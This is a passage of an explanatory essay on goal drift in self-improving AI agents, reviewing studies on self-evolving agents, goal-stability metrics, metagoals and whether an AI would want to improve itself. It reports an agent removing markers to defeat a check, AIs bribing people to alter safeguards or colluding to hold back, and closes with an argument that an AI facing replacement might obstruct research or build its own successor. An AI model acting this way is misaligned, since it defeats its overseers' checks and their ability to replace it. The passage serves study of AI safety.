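| SE-Agent: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow, 20 rounds: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

AFlow's new sequence made three attempts at each task and combined them in a final step that tended to favour the more detailed answer. The sequence looked harmless, and favouring detail helps with ordinary programming, but when someone asks for malicious software, the most detailed answer is often the most dangerous.

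Shao and colleagues also tracked two agents over time. When models trained themselves on coding problems they had invented, their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent with a memory behaved well for fifty rounds, and a test that ended there would have found no problem, but the agent suddenly became much less safe by the sixtieth. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started to associate refunds with good ratings.

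The repairs only partly worked. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. Damage from memories should be easier to undo once someone notices that the memories are the problem, because the model itself hasn't changed. In the tests of agents with memories of sales, service, medical and financial work, the same models did nothing unsafe when Shao and colleagues removed the memories.

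These experiments measured safety behaviour, which isn't the same as a goal. SE-Agent and AFlow were improving at programming, and they may have pursued that aim as consistently as before while losing a tendency to refuse that the improvement process didn't test. The results are good evidence that optimising one property can damage another within a few rounds, but weaker evidence about whether an agent would lose the goal it was optimising for.

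In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure goal drift more directly and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They put Qwen3-8B, a small language model, through up to 20 cycles of improvement on 189 tasks. Their goal drift index combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical properties of the model's output. The index averaged 0.335, below the limit of 0.44 they had set in advance, while scores rose by 18.3% in coding and 16.8% in mathematics.

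This is not strong evidence that the model's goals were stable. Sahoo and colleagues stopped a run as soon as its index passed the limit, so the most worrying runs couldn't continue. The index also measures outputs, which usually change when answers improve, even if the goal stays the same. The paper gives conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled down within 20 cycles.

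All these series are short compared with a billion rewrites. SE-Agent had three rounds, AFlow and *SAHOO* had 20, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had 80 in its main runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine also didn't retrain its language model, which Zhang and colleagues left for later work because of the cost. The model's developers decide when to train the next generation and what tests it has to pass, so a line of such models is not a single agent rewriting itself. Such a line has also had far fewer than a billion generations.

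The tests in these experiments would still be inadequate for a powerful agent. To keep its goal through 80 consecutive rewrites with 99% probability, an agent can have at most about a one-in-8,000 chance of losing it at each. Ruling out a higher risk would take about 24,000 trials without a failure per rewrite, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200. Its archive provides some protection, because developers who discover a fault in time can go back to an ancestor that doesn't have it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* treats the effect of much longer series of rewrites as an open question.

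### Letting goals change slowly

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes giving an AI a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change. He doesn't think an AI has to keep exactly the same goal. One kind of metagoal steers the system towards goals that stay the same. The other lets its goals keep changing, but only at a moderate pace.

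For stable goals, Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem. A contraction is a rule that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. A system that applies the rule repeatedly approaches a single point that the rule leaves unchanged. Suppose one number describes an agent's goal, and each rewrite halves the goal's distance from 2. An agent that starts at 10 moves to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on. He applies the same principle to probability distributions over everything the system might do.

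Contraction also limits the damage from small errors. If each rewrite multiplies the distance by *c* and then adds an error of at most ε, the distance eventually settles at no more than

ε / (1 − c)

With *c* = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the goal ends up within 0.02 of its target after any number of rewrites. Without the contraction, a billion errors in the same direction would add up to 10 million. In the compounding-failure argument, a goal is either kept or lost. Goertzel's approach suggests a way to stop small deviations from accumulating when later rewrites can correct them.

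But a contraction preserves its target, not the agent's original goal. In the example, an agent that starts at −100 also ends up at 2. The designers would have to make sure that the rule leads to the goal they want, and one large error in the rule could send every later version toward a different goal.

The metagoal for moderate change does not preserve the original goal. An agent that replaces at most 1% of its original goal at each rewrite could replace all of it in a hundred rewrites, much as small losses accumulate in a medical program with bio-creep. Goertzel accepts some change because he thinks human values are ambiguous and still evolving, so a precise copy of them would probably be incoherent. He suggests that an AI might let its goals evolve when it can do so safely and hold them steady when it is too uncertain.

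Goertzel rejects fixed safeguards for AI at or above human level. He expects the adaptable parts of a system to get around the fixed parts, and thinks an AI could persuade or bribe someone to change a supposedly unchangeable component. A second AI that guards the first is only as reliable as its own goals. The agent that removed its markers is a small example of an adaptable part defeating a check. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Goertzel's alternative has less support so far. He only sketches his proofs, expects no complete solution, and recommends experiments with existing systems.

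### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Salib suspects that there may be no long series of rewrites, because an AI able to improve itself would see that rewriting itself could endanger its goals. He argues that it might not be able to avoid this by copying its goal into its successor, since an AI made by present training methods may not know what its goal is.

He imagines an AI that its developers reward for making paper clips. In training, it might come to value bending metal, since that is how it usually earns the reward. If it trains a more capable successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would consider it a failure. The first AI can copy the reward rule exactly, but its own values are spread across billions of numerical weights that it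 can't interpret.

Salib cites a simple experiment in which something similar happened. Researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest.

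Salib then argues that an AI will probably recognise the danger before it becomes able to improve itself. To recognise it, the AI only needs to know that it has goals and that a successor might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs advanced knowledge of machine learning. Aligning a successor is harder still, because most ways of building a more capable AI don't produce an aligned one. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human level, at least if the decision is left to the AIs. He also thinks that AIs could agree to hold back more easily than people can, for example by showing each other their code.

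He acknowledges some exceptions. An AI could run on faster hardware, although building that hardware would take time and people might notice. It could make exact copies of itself, but if it values only the metal that *it* bends, each copy is a rival. People might also build more powerful AI without its help, or by using narrow systems that aren't aware of their own goals.

The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles this last exception. It improves because its designers run a loop that instructs it to, and no step in the loop checks whether the agent would approve of its successor. In the May 2024 version of his paper, Salib noted that GPT-4 could readily explain the danger of misaligned successors. But a model that can explain a danger when someone asks won't necessarily act on that knowledge when instructed to add a feature.

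Salib's argument is also weaker for changes that don't involve training. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its SWE-bench score from 20% to 50% without changing its language model's weights, so whatever that model had learned to value did not change either. An AI with the worries Salib describes could accept many such improvements. It would still have some reason for caution, since the agents that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe through new memories and new sequences of steps alone.

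A more general reply is that refusing may not protect the AI's goal either. Salib points out that people stop running old models when better ones appear, and he thinks this gives AIs a reason to obstruct human research. Suppose an AI couldn't do that without being caught, and it expects its developers to replace it within a year with a model that has a 5% chance of sharing its goal. It would then do better to build a successor with a 60% chance of sharing that goal, if it could.
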